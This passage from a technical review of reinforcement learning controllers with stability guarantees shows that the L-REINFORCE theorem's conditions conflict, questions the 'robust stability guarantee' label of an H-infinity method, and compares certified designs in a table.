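The theorem requires T, the number of steps per run, to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−θ)). The experiment used 20 runs of 250 steps, with ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and C = 1,000. The form of L makes α₂ at least 0.01. With these values, b₁ is at least 15, so each run would need more than 150,000 steps.

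The theorem's two conditions contradict each other, so longer runs would not help. When the changes in L over a run are summed, the intermediate values cancel, so L can fall by at most α₂C in total, however long the run is. The average fall per step is then at most α₂C/T, and it can reach ε only if T is at most α₂C/ε. But the length condition requires T to be more than (α₂ + α₃)C/ε, which is larger. The theorem as printed can therefore never certify a controller.

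The training method may still be useful. On a simulated cart and pole, L-REINFORCE brought the cart back to the centre with the pole upright. The standard REINFORCE algorithm, trained on the same amount of data, left the cart off-centre and the pole swinging. The main difference is that L-REINFORCE adds the final value of L in each run to the cost, which penalises policies that end a run with the plant in a bad state.

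### Is "robust stability guarantee" the right name?

Seven years earlier, members of the same group made a stronger claim in the title of *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). They train a policy against a learned opponent and use a Lyapunov function as the critic that guides training. Their theorem states that the loop is stable and has a limited gain from disturbance to cost if, for all disturbances up to a given size, a certain inequality holds on average over infinitely long runs.

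The algorithm checks that inequality only on batches of recorded steps, against an opponent that may have missed the worst disturbance. Training therefore does not prove the inequality, which the theorem assumes. The name would be fair if an engineer could establish the inequality for the disturbances that model errors cause. Without that proof, "robustness tested in simulation" describes the evidence better.

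That evidence is fairly strong for one task. In 2019, Han and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart of mass 1, then tested it with lengths from 0.2 to 2.0 and masses from 0.4 to 2.0. In most of these combinations, the pole never fell. The policy also usually kept the pole up after kicks that made the comparison methods fail almost every time. Its total cost was slightly higher than that of two other learned policies, partly because they dropped the pole sooner and so stopped accumulating cost.

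Sampled runs can support a weaker statement without a Lyapunov function. If 3,000 independent runs contain no fall, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a fall in such a run is below 0.1%. This bound applies to the plant, distribution of starting states and run length used in the sample. To cover a set of plants, the engineer has to sample the plants too, and the bound then applies to the proportion of failures across plants and runs. Robust stability requires that no plant in the set fail, which no finite number of successful runs can establish.

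### How the designs compare

| Design | Plants covered | What the proof gives | Certain or probable | Largest example | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Donti and colleagues) | All within a known error bound | Exponential stability | Certain | Planar drone, simulated | Cost from 2% below to 57% above plain PPO |
| Slope limits (Jin and Lavaei) | Linear part known, nonlinear part within limits | Finite gain | Certain if the limits hold for all inputs | 39-bus grid, simulated | Slightly worse than unrestricted learning at its best |
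| Verified neural V (Dai and colleagues) | One model | Stability from a stated region | Certain for the model | 3D quadrotor | Better than LQR |
| Average cost over sampled plants (Umenberger and Schön) | The sampled plants, or all between them with a common V | Stability and average cost | Certain for the sample; tested beyond it | 12 states, simulated | Lower cost than worst-case design |
| Mixed H2/H-infinity search | All errors within the gain limit | Stability and a bound on nominal average cost | Certain with exact gradients | One state, in the running example | Cost 6% above LQR in that example |
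| L-REINFORCE (Han and colleagues, 2026) | The plant that produced the runs | Nothing, because its conditions conflict | Meant to be probable | Cart and pole, simulated | Not measured |

The evidence from hardware is much more limited than the theory. Umenberger and Schön, like Turchetta and colleagues, used a single pendulum on a rotating arm. The 2026 tests of the levitated ball and of L-REINFORCE were in simulation, where the plant matches the engineer's model.
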